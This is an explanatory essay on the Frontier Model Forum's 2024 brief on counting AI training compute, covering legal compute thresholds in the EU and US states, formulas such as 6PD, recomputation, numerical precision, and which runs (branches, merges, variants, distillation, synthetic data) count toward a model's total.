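# The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 Brief on Measuring Training Compute

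## Compute thresholds in law and why the Forum wrote the brief

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* is an issue brief of about two pages, with seven recommendations for counting the arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published it on 2 May 2024. The count matters because laws base developers' duties on it. In the European Union, a developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train has to assess the model for large-scale risks and notify the European Commission. California has a similar threshold at 10^26. When the brief came out, a US executive order already had a 10^26 threshold. The European Parliament had passed the AI Act, which contains the 10^25 threshold, seven weeks earlier, but neither text included a method for counting the operations.

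### What training compute is

The models these laws cover are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as the model processes data, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are operations on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a Centre for the Governance of AI paper defending such thresholds, Heim and Koessler prefer the word "operations" because developers can also train with whole-number (integer) arithmetic and may do more of it in future.

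The figure is a total number of operations, which is easy to confuse with the operations per second that chip makers advertise. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed. At that rate, completing 10^25 operations in ten weeks would take about 5,300 A100s, and 10^26 would take about 53,000. Real training runs need more chips or more time because no run keeps its chips at peak speed throughout.

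Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs roughly $7 million and a 10^26 run $70 million. They assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which they call optimistic, and they leave out salaries and all computing other than the final large run. A developer's actual costs are therefore a good deal higher. They also report that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grows tenfold, the gap between the two thresholds, in about 20 months.

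### Why lawmakers use it

Legislators would like to regulate the danger a model poses, but nobody can measure that directly before the model exists. Training compute can serve as a proxy because it is correlated with risk through several steps. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, in how a model's loss (its error on the data it has to predict) falls as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them, and more people come to rely on them. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these correlations is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, and critics argue that it is getting cruder.

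The case for compute thresholds rests as much on convenience as on correlation. A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and has a strong commercial reason to do so when the run costs millions. A legal duty, such as guarding the model against theft, can therefore apply during training. Test scores and user numbers come too late for that. Compute can also be checked from outside. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm a figure without seeing the model's design or its data.

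A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms without a separate test of size, because large training runs are expensive. This exemption weakens as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, a 10^26 run will cost as much after about seven years as a 10^25 run did at the start, and a fixed threshold will apply to smaller and smaller companies.

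They add that compute is hard to game, since a developer who trains with less of it gets a weaker model, whereas a score on a particular benchmark can change without much change in what the model can do. That seems right about doing less computation, but a developer could also get under a threshold by doing the same computation and reporting less of it. How much less it could report depends entirely on the counting rules.

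They propose using a threshold only as a first filter to pick out the models worth a closer look. Evaluations of each model would then determine what precautions it needs. They compare the threshold with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create.

Heim and Koessler observe that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, which is awkward for a legal test, and they recommend following the Forum's guidance. They also think the exact details "are not critical", because compute grows fourfold a year. That is reasonable for the largest models, which will exceed any given threshold by a wide margin, but less convincing for a model close to one. If a developer's full count is 1.2 × 10^25, a counting rule that excludes a fifth of it puts the model below the European threshold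 and removes the presumption that brings the extra duties.

### The thresholds and their wording

Five American and European legal texts have set compute thresholds. Two are no longer in force, and one has not yet taken effect.

| Text | Threshold (operations) | What crossing it brings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, October 2023) | More than 10^26; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notice to the government, reports on security, results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
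| AI Act, Article 51(2) (EU, 2024) | More than 10^25 | Notice to the Commission, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; duties apply since August 2025 |
| Export rule on model weights (US, January 2025) | 10^26 | A licence to send the weights of closed models abroad | Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025 |
| SB 53 (California, September 2025) | More than 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
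| RAISE Act (New York, as amended March 2026) | More than 10^26 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident where California allows 15 days | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the pattern for the American texts. Its reporting duty covered any model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", or 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department wrote fuller technical conditions. The order also had a threshold for computing clusters, 10^20 operations per second, but that measures speed, not training compute as defined here. The order counted both integer and floating-point operations but gave no further guidance on what to include in the total, such as later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a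 narrower set of data), abandoned runs, or the computing used to prepare data.

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, once the "cumulative amount of computation" spent on training a general-purpose model passes 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities". The provider may argue that its model nonetheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. "Cumulative" implies that the total includes more than one stage of training, and recital 111 confirms this. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but are not binding.) As Heim and Koessler quote it, the recital includes computation from work that developers do before release to make the model more capable, and its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.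 Pre-training is the first and largest run. Synthetic data is training data generated by an AI model, so the EU total also includes some of the computation used to produce the data. Neither the article nor the recital gives a method of calculation, lists exclusions or mentions integer arithmetic, and the Commission did not publish guidelines on counting until July 2025.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration brought compute into export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a new control on the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models, with an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule excluded the collection and curation of training data from the count. It is the only one of the five texts with an express exclusion, but it is unclear whether a developer who has one model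 write training data for another is "collecting" that data. The control also covered modified models. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI laws, contains a note that foreign-produced weights remain covered after fine-tuning or quantisation (storing weights in a coarser number format). Exporters never had to comply, because the Commerce Department announced the rule's rescission two days before their deadline of 15 May 2025.

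With the order and the export rule gone, the remaining American thresholds are in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, repeats the order's threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations but goes further in specifying what counts toward it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. In reinforcement learning, the model tries things and the training process strengthens whatever scores well. The law covers a developer once it begins a run that it intends to take past the threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's large model is probably not covered, because the law defines a frontier developer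 by the computing power it has itself used or intends to use.

SB 53 has no provision on distillation, the training of a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Under a literal reading of the law, a student that took 10^24 operations to train is not a frontier model, however large its teacher was. The definition may change, because from 1 January 2027 California's Department of Technology must review it every year and recommend changes. The department must consider factors including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both are among Heim and Koessler's reasons for choosing compute.

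New York's frontier AI law initially covered distilled models, but the state later dropped that provision. A 2025 print of the RAISE bill from the New York State Senate set the threshold at 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, and it also counted any model produced by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. That version still covered distilled models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The replacement, which she signed on 27 March 2026, has neither the cost test nor the distillation clause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines a frontier model almost word for word as California does, including the references to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

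According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, New York's financial regulator received broad power to make rules under the act, which California's agency did not. The New York regulator could presumably use that power to set a method for counting compute.

### Federal action against the state laws

Both state laws have faced the threat of a federal challenge since 11 December 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Lawyers at DWT thought the California and New York laws could be "prime targets". The Justice Department instead took up a case against Colorado's AI Act, which covers automated decisions and has no compute threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency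 Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled. The other federal steps by the end of November 2026 were a White House framework asking Congress for a single national standard and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. An executive order or a policy statement cannot repeal a state statute, so California's 10^26 threshold remains in force and New York's is on course to take effect in January.

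Congress could change that. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist mostly of risk transparency and incident reporting requirements. Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force.

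The level of the threshold is also disputed. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked another draft bill, which he attributes to the AI company Anthropic, for treating every model above 10^25 operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This is an opponent's description of an unpublished draft, but a federal threshold of 10^25, the level used in Europe, would be ten times lower than the one the states use.

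### The Forum and its brief

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023 to promote safety research on the most capable models, work out good practice and share what they learned with governments. They were still its only members when the brief came out. Amazon and Meta joined eighteen days later, on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page, so the brief cannot be taken to represent their views. It was the Forum's second issue brief, after one on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

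The Forum says it wrote the brief because governments were tying safety measures to compute, and thresholds can only be consistent and proportionate if developers measure the same thing in the same way. The brief refers only to recent "proposals" and doesn't name the executive order or the AI Act. The Forum would find it "preferable to move towards thresholds based more directly on models' capabilities", but for now it accepts compute as one possible trigger for a closer evaluation. Heim and Koessler take the same position. The Forum has since published several pieces on assessing capabilities, but none that revises the brief.

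The recommendations rest on "expert consensus", but the brief does not identify the experts or describe how they reached agreement. It has no named author, references, data or worked example, and any reason it gives for a rule takes only a sentence or two. The rules could still be sound, since the engineers at these four companies probably knew as much about counting training operations as anyone, and some of the rules are close to common sense. But the same companies were among the most likely to cross the thresholds, and several of the rules reduce the reported total or the number of reports. The brief does not give the size of these reductions, so readers have to work it out themselves.

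The brief makes seven recommendations. It recommends counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, and choosing the method of calculation according to context. It advises leaving out recomputation, as well as discarded versions and branches. It advises treating a system as one model only if the system had at least some end-to-end training. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Finally, it recommends reporting only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months.

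## How the brief counts operations

Four of the brief's seven recommendations concern arithmetic. To see their effects, suppose a developer trains a language model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13), which are words and word fragments. The model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter on every token. Depending on how the developer counts, the training compute is between 9.0 × 10^24 and 2.25 × 10^25 operations, so it could fall below or above the EU threshold of 10^25.

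### Counting from the model's design

The Forum recommends choosing the method of calculation according to context, and it accepts two. In an architecture-based count, the developer puts the model's size and the amount of training data into a formula. The Forum calls this the more precise method and often the preferable one, though the brief doesn't include a formula. For most large language models the usual one is

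C ≈ 6PD

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Training starts with a forward pass, in which the model calculates a prediction. Each parameter multiplies one number, and the chip adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2PD over all the training data. A backward pass then works out how to change the parameters so that the error falls. At each layer of the model, the chip has to calculate how the error depends on that layer's parameters, which gives the adjustment. It also has to calculate how the error depends on the numbers that entered the layer, because the layer before needs this for its own adjustment. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass costs 4PD. (If a developer freezes some parameters,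 the chip can skip their adjustments, and they cost four operations per token instead of six.)

For the example, 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 gives 9.0 × 10^24, a tenth below the EU threshold.

In a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the number of active parameters. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a small gating network sends each token to a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic on that token. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. With all 671 billion it would give 6.0 × 10^25, but most of those operations were never performed. Experts that are idle for one token still add to what the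 model can do, since other tokens use them, so a mixture-of-experts model is usually more capable than a dense one with the same operation count. This is a weakness of compute as a proxy for capability, but it isn't a good reason to count operations that never took place.

### Counting from the chips

A hardware-based count starts from the machines:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

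Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is 20% to 60% for language models, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study that Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish.

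The brief's version of the formula multiplies "total chip-days used" by the chip's peak operations and leaves out utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the example run would need about 3,000 Nvidia H100s for 88 days. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The full formula gives 9.0 × 10^24 operations, as before, but the brief's version gives 2.25 × 10^25, more than twice the EU threshold. Across the utilisation range of 20% to 60%, the brief's version overstates the count by a factor of between 1.7 and 5.

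The Forum suggests that firms might use the hardware method for initial assessments, to narrow down the models that need a closer calculation. Counting operations at peak speed does no harm there, because a run that stays below a threshold even at peak speed can't have crossed it. But the Forum also calls both methods "valid" and doesn't confine the hardware method to screening. It may have assumed that developers would apply a utilisation factor, but read literally, the recommendation lets two developers report figures 2.5 times apart for identical runs.

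Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, list context-dependent calculation among the practices that would let developers "game the system". A developer near a threshold can calculate the total both ways and report the lower one. Casper et al. accept reasonable estimates when precise information is unavailable, so their objection is to letting developers choose the method.

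It is unclear which method a regulator should prefer. Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu (2023), in *Please Report Your Compute*, judged the architecture-based method generally more accurate and the hardware-based one often easier for complicated designs. They had also found that profilers, programs that measure a model's operations as it runs, sometimes count too many or too few, so neither method can be checked against an exact count. Erben and colleagues lean towards the hardware-based method for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. But it can't separate two jobs sharing a chip, which matters if the law counts only one of them, and it can't cover computation on another company's machines. Erben and colleagues would have developers report both figures and compare their geometric mean with the threshold, although an annex to their study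 gives the harmonic mean instead.

### Recomputation

The backward pass needs the activations, the intermediate values the model produced during the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia (2022) studied four models of 22 billion to a trillion parameters. Training each one the ordinary way needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an A100 chip. To save memory, developers discard most of the activations and calculate them again when the backward pass reaches them, a technique called recomputation or gradient checkpointing.

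Full recomputation repeats the whole forward pass, which adds 2PD operations and brings the total to 8PD. For the example, that is 1.2 × 10^25, a fifth above the EU threshold. Without these operations, the count returns to 9.0 × 10^24. The Forum would leave them out because they only save memory and don't make the resulting model more capable. This is correct to the extent that the chip only recalculates values it threw away, so a developer with more memory could get the same model from 6PD. If recomputation counted, two identical models could fall on different sides of a threshold because one developer had bought chips with less memory.

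Casper and colleagues disagree with the brief and want developers to count all the computation they actually use, including operations that the final model didn't need in theory. They list the exclusion of recomputation among the gaps that developers could exploit. They also point to some training techniques that involve many multiplications by zero. The hardware performs these multiplications even though they are unnecessary in theory, and the techniques often improve the model.

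That objection seems weak against excluding recomputed operations if the concern is capability, because recomputing doesn't improve the model, but it is stronger if the concern is verification. A cloud company can see how long the chips ran, but it can't tell from those records whether a quarter of the operations were repeats. A developer could claim full recomputation after doing much less, and deduct repeats it never ran. Casper and colleagues also propose itemised accounts with a justification for every exemption, which would make such a claim easier to check but would reduce confidentiality somewhat.

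The number of operations in dispute is often much smaller than 2PD. Full recomputation lengthened Nvidia's training runs by 30–40%, so developers have good reason to avoid it. Korthikanti and colleagues recomputed only the parts of each layer that use a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, this saved 70% of the activation memory and added 2.7% to the operations. For a 530-billion-parameter model, it added 1.6%. Adding 2.7% to the example would bring its total to 9.2 × 10^24 operations, still below the threshold.

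Excluding recomputation also affects the hardware formula, because engineers define utilisation in two ways. Model utilisation counts only the operations that one forward and one backward pass require, while hardware utilisation also counts recomputation. If the example run has a model utilisation of 40% with full recomputation, its hardware utilisation is about 53%. For the same chips over the same 88 days, the formula gives 9.0 × 10^24 operations with model utilisation and 1.2 × 10^25 with hardware utilisation. A developer following the Forum's advice needs model utilisation, but the brief's chip-days method has no input for it, so that method can't exclude recomputation.

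### Numerical precision

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's peak speed but makes rounding coarser. The Forum recommends counting every operation equally, regardless of precision, because it considers the total number of operations the primary driver of capabilities, though it acknowledges that the underlying workload may differ.

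Because operations count equally at any precision, moving to lower precision makes a threshold cheaper to reach. If the developer in the example switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, P and D don't change, so the count stays at 9.0 × 10^24. At the same utilisation, the run takes 44 days instead of 88, although in practice the speed gain is somewhat less than double. The developer could instead use the chips for the full 88 days and train on twice as much data. The count would then rise to 1.8 × 10^25, well over the EU threshold, at the same cost.

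A hardware-based count is correct only if it uses the chip's peak speed for the number format the developer used. Multiplying the 44 days by the chip's 16-bit speed, at 40% utilisation, gives 4.5 × 10^24, half the true figure. Sevilla and colleagues recommend reporting the number format for this reason. Choosing the right speed is harder for DeepSeek's model, because the company used a mixture of 8-bit and higher-precision arithmetic. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same peak speed as the H100 in these formats. Without a utilisation factor, multiplying those hours by peak speed gives 9.5 × 10^24 operations at the 16-bit speed and 1.9 × 10^25 at the 8-bit speed. The EU threshold lies between these two figures. The architecture-based figure was 3.3 × 10^24.

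Equal counting makes sense only if an operation in 8 bits contributes about as much to a model as one in 16. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, supply the best case for weighting operations by their bits, although their subject was efficient training and not law. They found that lowering precision has an effect like shrinking the model. With b bits, the effective number of parameters is about

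P × (1 − e^(−b/γ))³

where γ is a constant fitted to their experiments. The cube is there because rounding does separate damage to the parameters, the activations and the stored values that the model uses to relate tokens to one another. For cost they use C = (6/16)PDb, in which an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. On that scale the example run falls to 4.5 × 10^24 in 8-bit and 2.25 × 10^24 in 4-bit arithmetic.

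But their results also support the Forum's choice to count operations equally at every precision. After 465 training runs, they concluded that 16-bit arithmetic uses many more bits than necessary and that 7 or 8 bits give the best model for a fixed compute budget. A rule that halved the count for 8-bit training would therefore reduce the reported total far more than 8-bit training reduces the model's capability. Equal counting is harder to defend at very low precision, because they estimate that training below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to reach the same loss. Their models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold at the scale the laws cover.

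Later work on 4-bit training has mostly narrowed the gap. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format, and its loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version throughout training. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026), Kim, Saha and colleagues compared 4-bit with 16-bit training on a much smaller model, which had 430 million parameters and was trained on 12.8 billion tokens. Using 4 bits in both the forward and backward passes raised the loss by 1.1–1.7%, depending on the recipe. This is equivalent to losing more than 1–2% of compute, because loss falls slowly as compute rises, and their analysis suggests that part of the increase persists however much data the developer adds. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) tested recipes on larger models, with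 8 billion and 30 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens, and found that some layers had to stay in higher precision to recover accuracy.

Counting operations equally at every precision slightly overstates what a 4-bit run achieves, so the method errs towards including models. The brief comes from the companies that have to report, and a bit-weighted count would have served their interests better as they moved to faster formats.

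With 1-bit parameters, it becomes unclear what counts as an operation. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with additions, and suggest that the 6 in 6PD might fall to as little as 0.16. They base that number on the energy the chips use. The AI Act's threshold is in operations, and a count of operations would fall much less because the additions are still there.

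### The 5% tolerance

The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. It gives no reason, but presumably wants to save developers from tracking minor operations. Its examples include the embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers), the gating networks of mixture-of-experts models, and small additions and rescalings between layers. These make little difference because almost all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. If the total in the example were 5% too low, the true figure would be about 9.5 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold. The tolerance can affect whether a run crosses a threshold only if the run is already within about 5% of it.

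The formula 6PD can itself miss by more than that. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how models scale, uses a fuller version:

C = 6D × [L(4d² + 2Sd + 3dh) + dV]

Here L is the number of layers, d the width of the model, h the width of an inner part of each layer, V the vocabulary size and S the length of the training passages. Every term in the square brackets counts parameters except 2Sd, which covers attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the passage. That term grows with the length of the passage, and 6PD omits it.

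The example model could plausibly have 80 layers and a width of 10,000. With passages of 8,000 tokens, attention then adds 13% and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. But a language model only has to compare each token with earlier ones, and software that skips the other comparisons halves the addition, bringing the total to 9.6 × 10^24. The omission exceeds 5% in both cases. Erben and colleagues give the real example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which the simple formula, 6PD, gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. They regard the gap as small, and it is small for a model at four times the threshold. But a developer applying the Forum's 5% figure could not have used 6PD for Llama, and would have needed the detailed calculation to find that out.

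The two permitted methods differ even more. Erben and colleagues compared architecture-based and hardware-based estimates for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to calculate both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold difference was not exceptional. If the hardware-based estimate for the example were 1.4 times the architecture-based one, it would be 1.26 × 10^25, and the geometric mean of the two would be 1.06 × 10^25. The model would then be over the threshold by the hardware-based estimate and by the mean, but under it by the architecture-based estimate, which the Forum prefers.

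Outsiders made these estimates from published figures, and a developer with its own logs should be more accurate. The Forum's 5% tolerance also applies only to terms left out of a calculation, not to the accuracy of the whole result. Even so, a regulator who checks a reported total against chip records can expect a discrepancy several times the tolerance, and could not tell from it whether the developer had omitted 4% or 20% of the operations. Erben and colleagues suggest excusing developers from detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. They base this figure on the error that remains after averaging the two methods. The European Commission (2025) chose a margin of 30% for the whole estimate.

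## Which computation belongs to a model

Which runs are counted can change a total far more than how their operations are calculated. Suppose a developer wants to release a small, cheap model. It first trains a large teacher with 8 × 10^25 operations and keeps it in-house. It then uses 4 × 10^24 operations to generate private training data, 3 × 10^24 on branches that it abandons, and 7 × 10^24 to train the student, which it releases. Under a literal reading of the Forum's brief, the student's training compute is 7 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. Counting everything gives 9.4 × 10^25, more than thirteen times as much and just below the American threshold.

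The Forum's rule on discarded branches explains only a small part of that gap. Most of the gap comes from the teacher model's computation, and the brief doesn't mention distillation.

### Discarded versions and branches

Developers often try several versions of a model and continue with one. The Forum would not count the compute used on the others, because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". This reasoning is easy to accept for a version that simply failed, but harder to accept for one whose results guided the final design.

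*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes one of the harder cases. When fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter version, the researchers tried four learning rates (the setting for how far each training step moves the parameters) in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. If they kept one run, the other three used about 27,600 chip-hours and contributed only a better choice of learning rate to the final model. The Forum's rule excludes those three runs, which removes three quarters of that stage from the count. This has little effect on the total, because the project occupied 1,024 chips for about 56 days, or 1.4 million chip-hours, and the three runs are 2% of that. The 56 days don't include any substantial new research, which could have added much more.

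Erben and colleagues agree with the Forum and would count only the final run, because they see experimental branches as advancing the field in general, much as published research does. This reasoning fits experiments whose lessons apply to many models. For example, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek tested its reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model before applying it to one of 660 billion. The reasoning fits the Olmo runs less well, since the researchers were looking for the best settings for one base model.

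The Forum overlooks a better argument for the rule. Some legal duties begin before training ends, and a developer can't know in advance how many branches it will abandon. If abandoned branches counted, a string of failures could push a model over a threshold without making it more capable.

Restarts are a borderline case. When a run becomes unstable, the developer may resume from an earlier saved copy and discard the results of the operations performed after it. An architecture-based count omits those operations automatically, but a hardware-based count includes them unless the developer subtracts them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* records no such restarts, so the question does not arise for V3.

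### Systems made of several models

Many AI products contain more than one model. The Forum would treat these models as one only if the developer trained them together, at least partly, end to end. All the computation then counts toward a single total, apparently including each part's earlier separate training. If the developer only trained the models separately, each keeps its own total.

The Forum gives the example of a chat model with a separate safety filter. If the chat model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and the filter took 2 × 10^24, only their sum would exceed the EU threshold. Counting them separately is sensible here, because the filter blocks dangerous answers without making the chat model more capable, and a rule that added the two would discourage developers from using filters. Casper and colleagues would count everything upstream of the final system except work done only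 to reduce risks to society, so they would probably leave out the filter too. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety work, because it often improves capabilities as well and the two are hard to separate.

The same rule applies to a product that sends each question to one of several specialist models. Four specialists trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each add up to 2.4 × 10^25, but none would cross the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues wouldn't add them up either, because, they argue, such combinations rarely have capabilities that none of the parts had. I am less confident of this for models that check and build on each other's work.

 

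The brief sets no minimum for "partially". If the developer gave the four specialists a short joint run of 10^22 operations, they would count as one model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A developer close to a threshold could avoid the combined count by skipping the joint run.

The brief doesn't settle the case of two models merged by averaging their parameters. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 operations, makes two copies, and trains one further on code and the other on medicine, using 1.5 × 10^24 operations for each. It then averages the two sets of parameters without further training. Nobody has trained the merged model end to end, so under the Forum's wording it isn't a model. But unlike a chat model with a filter, it is a single set of parameters and runs like any other model.

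Three totals are plausible. One parent's compute is 9.5 × 10^24. Adding both parents in full gives 1.9 × 10^25, but this counts the base twice. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once and adding each copy's separate training, which gives 1.1 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. This seems right because it counts every operation that shaped the merged parameters exactly once, although they note that merging usually adds less capability than the extra compute suggests.

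Erben and colleagues differ from the Forum on mixture-of-experts models assembled from existing ones. They suggest counting only the largest constituent's compute, so a combination of ten models trained with 10^25 operations each would total 10^25. Under the Forum's rule, the total would be at least 10^26 once the developer had trained the combination further. The Forum's rule is stricter here, and Erben and colleagues accept that theirs could let a developer hide operations.

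### Variants of one model

The Forum's last recommendation concerns reporting and doesn't change the compute count. Developers often make many variants of one foundation model by training it further. If several exceed a threshold, the Forum recommends reporting only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. It argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and add little information. Developers can determine which variant is best using benchmarks, their overall judgement or other specified criteria.

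A developer might make a general assistant and a variant of it specialised in virology. If the assistant does better on most tests, the developer reports that one, even though the virology variant would be more useful to someone trying to make a pathogen. The brief allows developers to report other variants as well, especially ones that matter for another reason, such as wide deployment, but the developer still decides whether to report the dangerous one. The Forum also says that variants may have "qualitatively different capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that further reports would add little.

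A regulator could keep most of the saving by defining "best" separately for each field, so that a developer reports its strongest variant in biology and its strongest in hacking, as well as its strongest overall. The Forum's wording allows this because it accepts other criteria. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or whole families of models instead, but don't work out how.

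### Reasoning training

A variant can perform very differently from its base model after relatively little extra training. In a 2025 analysis of what compute totals miss, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, and co-authors from Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. The analysis estimated that the reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o. Its best guess is that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Training doesn't explain the whole gain, because o1 also used more computing when answering.

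According to the same analysis, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. By 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and the analysis concluded that reasoning training could soon be the larger part. Growth that fast can't continue for long, because a tenfold increase from 10% already brings reasoning training level with pre-training. In December 2025, *Olmo 3* still reported that pre-training took most of the chip-hours, with a "non-trivial share" going to later stages.

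Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first reasoning model, took 20% as much compute as pre-training its base model, V3. DeepSeek's figures suggest a smaller share. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 512 chips running for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours, which is under 4% of the 2.664 million used to pre-train V3. Chip-hours don't measure operations directly, so the two percentages aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is large.

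Reasoning training also raises the question of which operations to count within a run. In reinforcement learning, the formula 6PD leaves out the operations that generate the model's attempts. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the computation. They would include the self-play because it depended on the current state of the model. The brief has no rule on whether to count such operations.

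### Synthetic data, teachers and reward models

The brief also does not address computation used to produce training data. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind analysis estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o took computation equal to about 25% of phi-4's pre-training budget, which it describes as a relatively extreme case. The share is even higher for the student in the example, whose data took 4 × 10^24 operations. Recital 111 would include all of them, which brings the student's total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. At phi-4's 25%, the data would have taken 1.75 × 10^24 operations, and the total of 8.75 × 10^24 would have stayed below the threshold.

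Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce outputs, and train the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, so counting only the student's training would have left out nearly all of the compute involved.

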